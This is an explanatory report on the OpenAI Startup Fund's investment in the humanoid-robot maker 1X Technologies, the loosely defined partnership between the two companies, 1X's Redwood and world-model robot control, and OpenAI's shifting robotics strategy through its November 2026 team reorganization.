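# OpenAI and 1X Technologies: the investment, the collaboration and OpenAI's robotics strategy

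## What did the OpenAI Startup Fund buy when it backed 1X?

1X Technologies makes humanoid robots, machines shaped roughly like people and meant to work in spaces and with tools designed for people. Bernt Øivind Børnich, its chief executive, founded the company in Norway in 2014 as Halodi Robotics. It took the name 1X in 2023 and moved its headquarters to California in July 2025, according to *1X Technologies*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

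The company's first commercial robot, EVE, stands about six feet tall and rolls on two self-balancing wheels. Its jobs include night patrols, light logistics and hospital supply runs. A security operator can watch several EVEs from a browser and take control of one remotely, which is called teleoperation. Halodi had a large customer for EVE before OpenAI's fund invested. According to Contrary Research, the American alarm company ADT invested in Halodi in April 2021 and agreed in March 2022 to take 140 of the robots. Each cost about one million Norwegian kroner (roughly $100,000) to build, and ADT would pay about half that per year to lease it.

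NEO, the later robot, is designed for private homes. It walks on two legs and weighs about 30 kilograms. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, and planned to have remote operators do much of the early work. By its own count, it received more than 10,000 orders in the first week. No customer had received a robot by late August 2026, according to 新质动能's *豪掷400亿元！孙正义惨亏割肉后，又“接盘”机器人了* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's finances.

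Robots like these, and driverless cars, are forms of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. OpenAI is a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs have mostly sold products that handle text, images and code. The venture fund that backed 1X carried OpenAI's name but invested other people's money. The stake still looked like a step by OpenAI from software into hardware, and journalists have called 1X "OpenAI-backed" since 2023.

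### Whose money, and whose control

The OpenAI Startup Fund began in late 2021 to invest in young AI companies. A venture fund is usually a partnership in which limited partners supply most of the money and receive most of the profit, while a general partner chooses the investments and controls the fund. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported the fund's size as $175.25 million in a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The fund had fourteen investors, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI raises $175m in funding to invest in AI start-ups* (2023). Microsoft was one of them. Inquirer Business' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* reports that the money came from OpenAI's partners and that OpenAI itself was not an investor.

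OpenAI also did not legally control the fund when the fund invested in 1X. Altman personally owned it, rather than the company or its nonprofit, according to securities filings reported in Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the easiest way to start quickly, given OpenAI's structure, and had always been meant to be temporary. Axios pointed out the risk that Altman might have kept the fund if the board's dismissal of him in November 2023 had stood. The board reinstated him within days, and OpenAI would not say whether any contract would have stopped him from keeping it.

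A filing of 29 March 2024 ended Sam Altman's ownership of the fund, and control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner there since 2021. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) reports that Altman had raised the fund's money from outside limited partners and made its investment decisions, although OpenAI marketed it much like a corporate venture arm. OpenAI said in a statement that Quartz reprinted that the earlier structure had "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*.

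Because the fund holds the 1X shares, its general partner votes them and decides when to sell, and most of any gain goes to Microsoft and the other limited partners. If OpenAI had bought the shares itself, it would make those decisions and keep any gain. The general partner also has duties to the limited partners, so it cannot freely manage the stake to serve OpenAI's product plans.

In practice, the fund and OpenAI were less separate than this suggests. In March 2023, OpenAI's chief executive owned the fund and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, managed it. The fund used this connection to compete for deals. Clark reported in *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* that the strategy could tie a generation of young companies to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud services. 1X therefore gained access to OpenAI's management, which is useful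 to a robotics company that needs AI, but OpenAI gained no ownership stake in 1X.

OpenAI has since reportedly set up a second fund on different terms. Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an investor directory entry, describes a $400 million fund, reported in August 2026, with OpenAI as its sole investor. A robot maker backed by that fund would be taking OpenAI's own money, but the 1X investment came more than three years earlier.

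### The round of March 2023

1X (2023) announced on 23 March 2023 that it had raised $23.5 million in a Series A2, an early-stage sale of shares to investors. The OpenAI Startup Fund led the round. Other investors included Tiger Global, an American investment firm, and the Norwegian investors Sandwater, Alliance Venture and Skagerak Capital. 1X also named Thursday Ventures, Type One and an individual, Trevor Blackwell, as key participants. The company planned to spend the money on developing NEO and on manufacturing more EVEs in Norway and North America.

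The OpenAI Startup Fund was one of at least eight backers that together invested $23.5 million in 1X. A common account wrongly attributes the whole amount to OpenAI itself. 1X contributed to the confusion by putting "led by OpenAI" in the headline of its announcement and listing "OpenAI" among the participants, while giving the fund's full name only in the text. Press headlines used similar wording, such as Tech.eu's *Norway’s 1X raises $23.5 million in OpenAi-led round*. 1X's law firm, Goodwin, later described the 2023 financing as "led by OpenAI and Tiger Global" in *1X Technologies Closes $100 Million Series B* (2024).

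Neither 1X nor the fund published how much the fund invested. The amount was below the $23.5 million total, because other investors contributed. If the fund paid the most, as lead investors usually do, and the eight named participants were the only ones, it paid at least $2.9 million.

1X raised $100 million in its next round, a larger Series B that closed in January 2024. Goodwin put the total raised in under twelve months at more than $125 million. With $23.5 million as the upper end of its investment, the fund supplied less than about 19% of that total, assuming it did not also invest in the Series B. The Decoder's *1x Robotics raises $100 million to launch general-purpose robot* gives a higher total of nearly $137 million, presumably because it includes money from the Halodi years. On that total, the fund's maximum share falls to about 17%.

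Sources disagree on whether the OpenAI Startup Fund invested again in 1X's Series B. They agree that EQT Ventures, a European venture firm, led the round. The Decoder names Samsung NEXT, Nistad Group, Sandwater and Skagerak Capital as other participants and says there were more. Sacra names Samsung NEXT, the OpenAI Startup Fund and Tiger Global. Sacra's version is plausible on its face, because existing investors often buy into a later round to keep their percentage from shrinking. However, Sacra places Nistad, Sandwater and Skagerak only in "earlier funding rounds", and the two names it gives instead are the best-known backers from 2023, so it seems to have mixed up the rounds. It would also be odd for 1X, which had put OpenAI in a headline ten months before, not to name the fund if it had invested again. The evidence leans towards the fund having stayed out, but The Decoder's list is incomplete,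 so it can't rule out that the fund took part.

On 2 February 2024, about two weeks after the Series B, a separate partnership called OpenAI Startup Fund SPV I filed a notice with the SEC. An SPV, or special-purpose vehicle, is a pool of money that investors typically raise for a single deal, outside the main fund. The notice, *Form D* (2024), does not identify what the partnership meant to buy, and nothing except the date connects it to 1X.

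### From money raised to ownership

Even an exact figure for the fund's share of the money would not be enough to calculate its share of the company. An investor's initial ownership is the amount invested divided by the company's post-money valuation, which is the value the investors and the company agree on for the whole business, including the new money. Each later sale of new shares dilutes that holding. If a later round sells a fraction *f* of the enlarged company, an earlier investor who buys nothing more keeps (1 − *f*) of the original percentage.

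The fund's share of the money 1X raised could differ widely from its share of the company. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the fund paid $10 million, which is 8% of $125 million. It would have bought 12.5% of 1X at a post-money valuation of $80 million, but only 5% at $200 million. If 1X then sold a fifth of the company in the Series B, those stakes would shrink to 10% and 4%. The two shares also differ because founders and employees hold stock for which they paid little or no cash, and because investors can sell shares to one another. Goodwin mentions a "significant secondary transaction" in the Series B, meaning that existing holders sold shares to new ones, but does not identify the sellers, who may or may not have included the fund.

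1X never published the March 2023 valuation, so no one outside can do this sum with real numbers. Nor did it or the fund disclose the other terms that would show how much influence the investment carried:

- the percentage of 1X that the fund received;
- whether the fund got a seat on 1X's board, and with it a vote on the company's main decisions;
- whether either side promised exclusivity, for instance that 1X would use only OpenAI's models;
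- whether OpenAI or the fund got a right to buy the company later, or to match another buyer's offer.

We can infer a little about the last two from later events. OpenAI went on to back Figure, a direct competitor of 1X, so any promise of exclusivity did not stop it from backing other humanoid makers. OpenAI also had to negotiate when it became interested in owning 1X.

### Two would-be buyers

OpenAI and 1X discussed an acquisition in 2025, but the talks failed. The news came out only in August 2026, from anonymous sources in a report by the technology publication The Information, which 智东西 summarized in *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026). No price or reason for the failure has emerged. By the same account, OpenAI was also considering a humanoid robot of its own. The talks suggest that the 2023 investment gave OpenAI neither control of 1X, which would have left nothing to acquire, nor an option to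 buy it at a set price, which OpenAI could have exercised. A right to match a rival's offer is harder to rule out, because it would apply only after a rival made one.

In September 2025, The Information reported that 1X had told investors and employees it wanted to raise as much as $1 billion at a valuation of at least $10 billion. It reportedly raised less than $500 million.

The target was more than twelve times 1X's valuation "from a January financing". Sources differ on the year, but January 2025 is the better date. An article from September 2025 that mentions January without a year most naturally means January 2025, and 新质动能 gives that date, with a valuation of $820 million. The figures fit, since $10 billion is 12.2 times $820 million. Sacra dates the valuation to January 2024, the month of the Series B, probably because it lists no 1X round in January 2025 and so attached the valuation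 to the last round it knew of. The $820 million therefore cannot be used to calculate how much the Series B diluted the fund.

The second would-be buyer was SoftBank, the Japanese investment group led by Masayoshi Son. In August 2026 it was in talks to buy a majority of 1X at a valuation of about $6 billion, according to The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X*. That is about seven times the January 2025 valuation but, as 新质动能 noted, below the price at which 1X had last sold shares. A majority stake would cost more than $3 billion. Each percentage point the OpenAI Startup Fund still held would be worth $60 million, more than twice what all the investors together paid in March 2023. The fund's limited partners would collect most of any gain.

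SoftBank stopped making its humanoid Pepper in 2020 after about 27,000 units, and in July 2026 it gave up its last shares in Boston Dynamics, the maker of the Atlas robot. But it was also investing in robotics again, and in October 2025 it agreed to pay about $5.4 billion for the robotics business of the Swiss engineering group ABB. Neither SoftBank nor 1X had announced a deal when their talks became public, as 芯智能头条's *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* noted, and no completed purchase is on the public record as of early December 2026. *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported SoftBank's November investment in Agile Robots, a Munich company that planned to build about 2,000 humanoids in 2026. SoftBank already held shares in Agile Robots while it was negotiating with 1X, so the new investment is weak evidence that it has dropped the 1X deal.

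A purchase by SoftBank would also give 1X and OpenAI a shared shareholder. SoftBank has committed about $64.6 billion to OpenAI for roughly 13% of the company, according to 芯智能头条. If it also held a majority of 1X, SoftBank could encourage the two companies to work together and choose 1X directors who would support this, though OpenAI itself would still have no vote at 1X.

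## Did OpenAI and 1X build robots together?

There is no public record of a robot, AI model or research paper that OpenAI and 1X made together. 1X called OpenAI a partner, and Børnich said the relationship had helped with NEO. It is hard to tell what that help was, because the two companies described it in only a few general sentences, and 1X later explained its AI in detail without crediting OpenAI with any of it.

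### What the companies said

In the subtitle of its March 2023 funding announcement, 1X said it was "partnering with OpenAI" to increase its efforts to build NEO. Later in the announcement, it described the purpose of the money in almost the same words, "to increase the efforts of building" the robot, so the partnership may have been no more than the investment. 1X did not mention joint research, shared staff or early access to OpenAI's models. Børnich said the two companies were "aligned in our missions".

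Brad Lightcap, speaking for the fund, committed OpenAI to even less. He endorsed 1X as an investor, saying the fund "believes in the approach and impact that 1X can have" on work, but he did not describe any work by OpenAI.

1X also used the word "partner" loosely. Tech.eu noted that 1X's website at the time listed OpenAI under "Partners" with NVIDIA, Tiger Global and ADT Commercial. That list mixed a chip maker, an investor and a customer, so OpenAI's inclusion does not show that its engineers worked on robots. Landymore reported in *Oh God… OpenAI Is Working on a Humanoid Robot* in April 2023 that details of the collaboration "prove elusive".

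Three later articles date the partnership to 2022, a year before the fund invested. Covering the Series B in January 2024, VentureBeat wrote that 1X had partnered with OpenAI in 2022 and begun using AI models to make its robots more intelligent. The Decoder gave the same account. Demaitre (2024), in *1X Technologies raises $100M Series B to advance NEO humanoid robot*, wrote that the aim was to develop "embodied learning". None of them cited a document or quoted anyone for the date, and no first-hand source for it has been found. All three were covering the same funding round and may have relied on the same background material, so they can't be counted as independent confirmations.

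Some contact before 2023 is plausible. According to *Meet Bernt Bornich CEO of 1X*, Chris's notes from watching an interview, Børnich recalled talks with Altman about embodied AI as far back as 2021. But 1X's turn to AI in 2022 has a better-documented explanation. Contrary Research links it to 1X hiring Eric Jang, a former Google Brain researcher, and putting NVIDIA processors in its robots.

Jang went on to lead 1X's AI work. At Google he had worked on robots that learn by imitating people. In *Leaving 1X*, Jang (2026) recalled working from his garage with his first hire, when 1X had about 40 people in Norway and two in Texas. He described video models as 1X's main technical bet and mentioned no help from OpenAI. The omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't help, because a farewell post is not a full technical history.

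Børnich gave his most specific account of the relationship in January 2024, in TNW's *Domestic humanoid backed by OpenAI closer to market after $100M raise* (2024). He called the partnership "crucial in providing insight into future developments and trends in AI" and said it had helped 1X focus on NEO, particularly on "cloning human thought and behaviour into a machine". This sounds like advice about where AI was heading. He did not mention shared code or joint engineering.

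That same month Børnich told Demaitre that NEO would handle most tasks by itself, but that for long-term reasoning and planning it "initially relies on external cloud-based models ...". This is the closest thing to a first-hand statement that NEO used an OpenAI product. The word "like" makes it unclear whether 1X was using OpenAI's models or Børnich was only giving an example. Using them would not have required a partnership, because OpenAI sells access to its models to developers generally.

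Chris goes further, writing that 1X was working closely with OpenAI and that NEO would use OpenAI's vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The notes are undated but describe 2024 as the year ahead. They are also second-hand and describe a plan, so they don't establish that 1X carried it out. By contrast, when OpenAI teamed up with Figure in early 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI would build specialized models for Figure's robots.

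By 2025, 1X was emphasizing its own models. That February, it introduced a new version of the robot, NEO Gamma, and said that a "1X developed language model" handled conversation. It also announced a research collaboration with NVIDIA, in which staff from the two companies spent a week in 1X employees' homes teaching NEO to do the dishes. In a June 2025 interview, Børnich argued that robots need a large model trained on their plans, their actions and the results. *1X Technologies CEO on deploying 100 NEO humanoid robots into homes* (2025), a summary by TBPN Digest, does not mention OpenAI, but it may have left something out.

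### How Redwood controls the robot

1X introduced Redwood in June 2025 as the model it would deploy to homes. It is a robot policy, a learned program that turns what a robot senses into movements. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes how a spoken request becomes movement:

1. A language model that runs outside the robot listens to the owner and works out what NEO should do.
2. Another program, also outside the robot, converts that goal into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
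3. Redwood combines the vector with camera images and with readings of the positions and forces at NEO's joints.
4. Redwood produces commands for the arms, hands, pelvis and legs, about five times a second.

Controlling the whole body together lets NEO lean into a heavy door or brace a hand against a wall while it pulls. Redwood has 160 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It is small enough to run on the processor inside NEO, so the robot can keep working where the internet connection is poor, although the voice step still needs a connection.

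1X trained Redwood on recordings of EVE and NEO working both autonomously and under teleoperation. The NEO recordings came from 1X's offices and employees' homes. Redwood learned which movements to make from the successful attempts. 1X also trained it to locate NEO's hands and nearby objects in the camera image, and used failed attempts for this as well as successful ones. 1X gave no success rates in its post.

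### How the world model controls the robot

Policies like Redwood learn mostly from robot data, which is expensive to collect. 1X estimates that such models need tens of thousands of hours of it to learn tasks that people find simple. Internet video is far more plentiful and shows people doing almost every household chore, but it does not include the commands a robot would need to do the same.

1X's answer is a world model, a model that predicts what will happen next in a scene. The company first used one as a simulator. According to Contrary Research, that model took a proposed action and predicted its result, so engineers could test policies without running a robot. In January 2026 1X (2026) introduced 1XWM, which works in the opposite direction. It first predicts a video of the finished action and then recovers the movements:

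1. The system receives a text instruction and one image from NEO's camera.
2. A video model with 14 billion parameters generates five seconds of video in which NEO carries out the instruction. This takes 11 seconds on several processors.
3. A second model, called an inverse dynamics model, compares frames of that video and estimates the movements that would take NEO from one to the next. This takes one second.
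4. NEO performs those movements.

The system therefore needs 12 seconds of computing for 5 seconds of movement. If NEO has to wait for each new clip, it will stand still for about 70% of a longer job. 1X had also not yet added replanning, which would let NEO look again and correct its movements as it worked.

1X started with a video model already trained on internet video. It trained this model further on 900 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, and then on 70 hours of robot data, nearly all of it showing NEO picking things up and putting them down. 1X trained the inverse dynamics model separately on 400 hours of robot data, which included random motions. Random motions are useful because this model only has to learn how NEO's body moves, not how to do a chore. NEO's human shape matters because the method works only if the robot can physically make the movements that the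 video model learned from people.

The published results are mixed. NEO succeeded in 30% of attempts to pull a tissue from a box. When the system generated eight videos and NEO acted on the best one, the rate rose to 45%. 1X did not state how many attempts it made. If there were 20 under each condition, the smallest number that gives both percentages exactly, NEO would have succeeded six times and then nine, and chance could easily produce that difference.

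1X ran each task 30 times in its main tests. Its chart appears to show no successes at drawing a smiley face or pouring cereal, and 1X described both kinds of task as challenging. Even when a video looked right, NEO sometimes reached too far or not far enough, because the video model estimates depth poorly.

1X also tested which parts of the training mattered, including the first-person human video and the captions, which describe the training videos in text. Many captions were very short, so 1X had a vision-language model write more detailed ones. NEO succeeded at scrubbing a dish, the hardest task in this comparison, only when the training had included both the human video and the detailed captions. Every version did about equally well at grabbing a bag of chips, a task that resembled the robot data. The people running these trials knew which version they were testing, so their expectations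 could have affected the results.

In its press release, 1X (2026) said that NEO could now "turn any request into an AI capability on demand". The tests support a narrower claim, that NEO can attempt chores it wasn't specifically trained to do and sometimes succeeds.

### One chore, from request to remote operator

Suppose an owner asks NEO to scrub a dish. The request can be spoken or typed, according to The Robot Report. 1XWM takes the instruction and an image of the sink and generates a video of NEO scrubbing. The second model converts the video into movements for NEO to make. Five seconds is enough for a few strokes, so a dirty dish would take several rounds. If the video shows NEO picking up the wrong object, NEO will try to do the same. 1X found that the success rate after bad videos was close to zero.

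If NEO can't do a chore, its owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", who guides the robot through it, according to iFixit. The owner approves the session, and a light on NEO's ear shows that someone is watching, according to Captain Compliance's *Privacy and Security Risks of the 1X Neo Robot*. NEO streams live video and sound to the operator. In 1X's training studio, operators steer the company's robots with virtual-reality equipment. During teleoperation, the operator decides what NEO does, in place of Redwood or 1XWM.

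It is unclear how quickly an operator could step in if NEO got stuck halfway through the dish. Operator sessions are scheduled, which suggests a wait, but VentureBeat described remote control as a fallback for robots that run into trouble, which would require a faster response. No customer had a NEO by late August 2026, so this sequence is based only on descriptions of the product.

Teleoperation also produces training data, since a policy can learn from a recording of an operator scrubbing a dish. In January 2024, 1X had 12 full-time operators and 20 robots collecting such data in its studio, Børnich told Demaitre. According to TBPN Digest, he regards teleoperation as a way to get started, because it takes too much labor to sustain for large numbers of robots. He plans to put robots in homes when they succeed perhaps half the time and have them learn from their successes and failures.

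### Does NEO use any OpenAI model?

No public document shows that NEO uses an OpenAI model. 1X describes Redwood, which controls movement, as its own. An outside company's model could fit in three other places, and 1X has not named the model in any of them.

- **Speech.** 1X did not identify the language model that interprets spoken requests for Redwood. It may be the one that 1X said it developed itself for NEO Gamma, or a commercial service from OpenAI or a competitor.
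- **Captions.** 1X did not name the vision-language model that wrote the detailed captions for 1XWM's training videos. It cited OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 only as earlier evidence that detailed captions help, and anyone can apply that published finding.
- **Video.** 1X did not name the video model on which it built 1XWM. OpenAI's Sora is an unlikely candidate. 1X mentioned it as an example of a model whose videos are not accurate enough to control a robot, and further training would have required access to Sora's parameters, which OpenAI kept private.

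1X has named NVIDIA as a research collaborator and thanked the computing company Verda for helping to run 1XWM. Since 1X credits outside help and advertised its connection to OpenAI in 2023, it would probably have mentioned a large OpenAI contribution to Redwood or 1XWM. A smaller role, such as a paid speech service, could easily go unmentioned. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) does not settle the matter, because it covers the website and lists only broad categories of service providers.

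1X has since invested further in its own research. Koetsier's *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab* reports that the company opened a World Model Lab in 2026 under Sam Sinha, a founding researcher at the video-generation company Luma AI. Børnich argued that developers are wrong to treat robot data as an afterthought to an existing model.

The evidence shows that OpenAI invested in 1X and that 1X announced a partnership but never defined it. Børnich's statement that OpenAI offered useful insight is credible, since he was there, but OpenAI has not described what it provided. The claims that the partnership began in 2022 and that NEO would use OpenAI's vision-language model are less well supported. The two companies may also have worked together privately, or tried OpenAI's models in early versions of NEO. Their acquisition talks in 2025 show that they stayed in contact, but not that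 their engineers worked together.

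## How does 1X fit into OpenAI's robotics strategy?

OpenAI's investment in 1X was early and fairly small, and OpenAI had no robotics team at the time. It had built robots itself until 2020, looked to other companies for the hardware from 2023, and then went back to building its own. By August 2026 it was planning a humanoid that could one day compete with 1X's NEO. Its stated reasons for these changes mostly concern where to get the data to train robots and whether robots need specialized AI.

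### The robot hand, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 OpenAI's research plans included a robot that could do basic housework, the job 1X now intends for NEO. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a Chinese history of the company's robotics work, describes robots as one of several routes OpenAI was then exploring towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-like AI. The team trained its robots mainly in simulation, where it could run many attempts at once without breaking anything.

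OpenAI's best-known machine was Dactyl, a robotic hand that learned in 2018 to turn a block to a chosen position. In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of the hand solving a Rubik's Cube in roughly four minutes, according to *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (Urwin, 2025). No simulator matches the real world exactly, so the researchers varied the simulated friction, the weight of objects and the way the hand moved. A policy that could handle all these variations was more likely to work on a real hand.

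To test this, the researchers put a glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers and prodded it with a toy giraffe. The hand made mistakes but kept going. The achievement was in the finger movements, because a separate algorithm worked out which way to turn the cube.

OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020. The DeepLearning.AI article *bye bye bots* reported that OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba revealed the closure only in 2021, on a Weights & Biases podcast. This is probably why some accounts date it to that year. Zaremba said that a lack of data was holding the work back and that OpenAI could move faster towards AGI by other means. Robot data is slow to collect, hardware breaks, and experience with one robot hand may not carry over to another, whereas language models could learn from text already on the internet.

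Altman later gave a more practical explanation, telling Bill Gates that OpenAI had started on robots too early and that "bad simulators and breaking tendons" had distracted it from other work (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*). He said the company had realized it first needed "intelligence and cognition", which it could adapt to physical machines later.

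### Three bets on other companies

In the same conversation, released in early 2024, Altman said OpenAI was starting to invest in promising robotics hardware platforms. The OpenAI Startup Fund had already led 1X's funding round in March 2023. Neither OpenAI nor the fund published a robotics plan with that investment, so Altman's remark is the closest thing to a stated strategic reason for it.

The deal with Figure was larger and much better defined. In February 2024, Figure, a Californian startup less than two years old, announced that it had raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Microsoft, Nvidia and what O'Brien calls OpenAI's startup-funding division, presumably the same fund that had backed 1X. The round was almost 29 times the size of 1X's, but the amount that came from OpenAI's side is not public.

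Figure and OpenAI also agreed to develop AI models for humanoids, with OpenAI to supply the models and Figure the robots. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, said the company had "always planned to come back to robotics" and saw "a path with Figure" to explore what humanoids could do with capable models, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA and Microsoft-backed humanoid robot maker signs with OpenAI*.

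Within weeks, in March 2024, the companies demonstrated a Figure robot that answered a person's questions while it identified objects on a table, handed over an apple and put dishes away. Figure later used OpenAI models for speech and vision in its next robot, Figure 02.

Much less is known about the stake in Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose AI for robots. *OpenAI ‘considered’ building a humanoid robot*, a short news article, lists the company among OpenAI's investments without giving a date or an amount. The article also calls 1X an OpenAI investment, so we can't tell from its wording whether the money for Physical Intelligence came from OpenAI or from the fund.

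| | 1X | Figure | Physical Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | February 2024 | By December 2024 |
| Size of whole round | $23.5 million | $675 million | Not stated |
| Investor | OpenAI Startup Fund | OpenAI's startup-funding division | Named only as "OpenAI" |
| Joint work | None published | Agreement to develop models; demonstration in March 2024; OpenAI models in Figure 02 | None known |
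| How it ended | No announced end; acquisition talks failed in 2025 | Figure ended the agreement in February 2025 | No known end |

Figure is the only one of the three that OpenAI is publicly known to have worked with on robots. 1X may have gained from OpenAI's advice, but OpenAI put its announced engineering effort into Figure, a rival, less than a year after the fund backed 1X.

### Why Figure ended the agreement

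Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, announced on 4 February 2025 that the company was ending its partnership with OpenAI. He said Figure had found it needed to "vertically integrate robot AI", meaning that one company should develop both the AI and the robot. "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025).

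A robot maker sees where its machines fail and can use those failures to train the next version of the model. If another company owns the model, the two companies have to agree on who collects the data and how to use it. 宋 argues that Figure could shorten this process by controlling the model itself.

Two days later Adcock was more dismissive, writing that large language models were "getting smarter yet more commoditized" and had become "the smallest piece of the puzzle" for Figure. He said the harder problem was designing models that could control a robot at high speed. According to ForkLog, he also blamed OpenAI for not focusing enough on putting AI into physical objects.

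The Decoder suggested a different motive for the split, that OpenAI could become Figure's competitor because it was rebuilding its own robotics team and planning hardware. The article includes no response from OpenAI, so the public explanation is almost entirely Adcock's.

Adcock's account is plausible. Later that month Figure introduced its own model, Helix, which separates slower processing of images and language from faster control of the motors. Mossalgue reports in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* that Figure said it had trained Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour. Figure must therefore have been working on a replacement before it left. But Adcock was about to promote that replacement, which gave him a reason to play down OpenAI's contribution. The Decoder's explanation is also compatible with his, since a company has even more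 reason to control its own AI when its supplier may become a rival.

### Building in-house again

In December 2024, The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge of the discussions, reported that OpenAI had considered building a humanoid. In November, OpenAI had hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware at Apple and on Meta's Orion glasses, to lead robotics and consumer hardware. In January 2025, OpenAI filed a trademark application that mentioned "user-programmable humanoid robots", according to Urwin.

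In February 2025, the month Figure ended their partnership, OpenAI began setting up a laboratory in San Francisco to collect the real-world data it had lacked in 2020. By January 2026 the laboratory had more than quadrupled in size and employed about 100 data collectors in three shifts, according to a Business Insider investigation summarized in 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). The workers used 3D-printed controllers to steer robot arms through chores such as folding laundry and putting bread in a toaster, while cameras recorded the results. Early tasks were as simple as placing a rubber duck in a cup. The laboratory had one machine resembling a humanoid but mainly used the arms. OpenAI also planned a second site in Richmond, California.

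Like OpenAI, 1X trains robots on teleoperation data, but it records its own humanoids rather than arms made by another company, which OpenAI mostly used. Recordings from a fixed arm contain no examples of balancing or walking.

OpenAI was preparing to make hardware too. In January 2026 it invited proposals from American manufacturers of motors, gearboxes and other parts, and planned to choose suppliers in 2027. Altman also considered running robotics and consumer hardware as separate businesses that could raise their own money. OpenAI dropped the idea, partly because it might still have had to include the businesses' losses in its accounts, according to 凤凰网, citing The Wall Street Journal. Kalinowski had resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon.

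Altman publicly introduced OpenAI Robotics on 31 May 2026. He said the team had grown out of a research effort, led by Aditya Ramesh, to simulate the world. That effort had also absorbed the team behind the video generator Sora. OpenAI Robotics' robots would first help skilled workers build infrastructure. The long-term aim was "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*.

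By 19 September, a search for "robotics" on OpenAI's careers site returned 27 posts, up from 11 in May, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026). 宋 counts 19 posts at the May launch, perhaps using a different method. Several were for jobs designing gears, motors and actuators, the powered joints that move a robot. Others were in safety, purchasing and commercial law. One advertisement called OpenAI "a growing hardware company" and described a path from prototypes to high-volume manufacturing.

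A company that only wanted to supply software would not need to design its own gears. 虎嗅 argues that OpenAI, starting from software, had reached the same conclusion as Adcock, that whoever designs the body decides what the robot can sense and do, and so what data it produces. That is a reasonable reading of the job advertisements, but they show only what OpenAI wanted to hire people for, not what it had built.

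In August 2026, Altman was asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centers. He answered "Both" and added, "We will definitely do a humanoid." Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* attributes the statement to the Sources podcast, while Mossalgue places it in a TIME interview of 26 August. Altman expected industrial work to come before homes. OpenAI had disclosed no prototype, production target or manufacturing partner at the time. He later set 2027 as the target for a first public demonstration.

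### When did OpenAI rebuild the team?

Accounts differ on when OpenAI's second robotics team started. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, puts the start in 2024, The Decoder puts it in January 2025, and 宋 dates it to Altman's announcement in May 2026.

These dates seem to refer to different stages of the same effort. OpenAI was recruiting robotics researchers in 2024 and hired Kalinowski that November. It advertised jobs working on sensors and mechanical parts in early 2025, around the time it began its data laboratory. The team first appeared in public under its own name in May 2026. 宋's figure of 166 days for the team's life is correct if counted from that announcement, but it understates the length of the effort, which lasted about two years.

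Altman traced the team's origins to Ramesh's research group, while Kalinowski had led robotics alongside consumer hardware. OpenAI may have merged two groups or moved the work from one to the other, but it has not said which.

### The break-up of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI confirmed to Shao that it had disbanded the stand-alone team. The robotics researchers joined its main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware staff moved to the Applied division under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The change was recent enough that OpenAI still had a booth reserved at a robotics conference in Austin that week, though Shao found it empty.

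OpenAI said it was trying to speed up its robotics work. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora, which have to capture some of how the physical world behaves. According to 宋, the plan was for a video model to learn this first and then transfer it to robot policies. OpenAI then found that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. These models are trained on language, code and images and used for many tasks, so if they can also run robots, a separate team building robot models has less to do. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

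OpenAI also had financial reasons to reorganize. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter, and it was seeking new funding and preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests", and the company had since dropped Sora. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, O’Shei (2026) also connects the decision to cost-cutting before a listing.

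The technical explanation is credible, but it accounts better for moving the researchers than for moving the hardware staff. A better general-purpose model does not reduce the work of designing a joint or a gearbox. OpenAI may have wanted its hardware teams under one manager, or to spend less on robots. The job advertisements give little evidence either way. According to 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*, OpenAI engineer David Schnurr said that 15 robotics posts remained open, out of more than 800 across the company. That is fewer than the 27 in September, but the two counts may not cover the same jobs, and OpenAI could have filled some of the posts.

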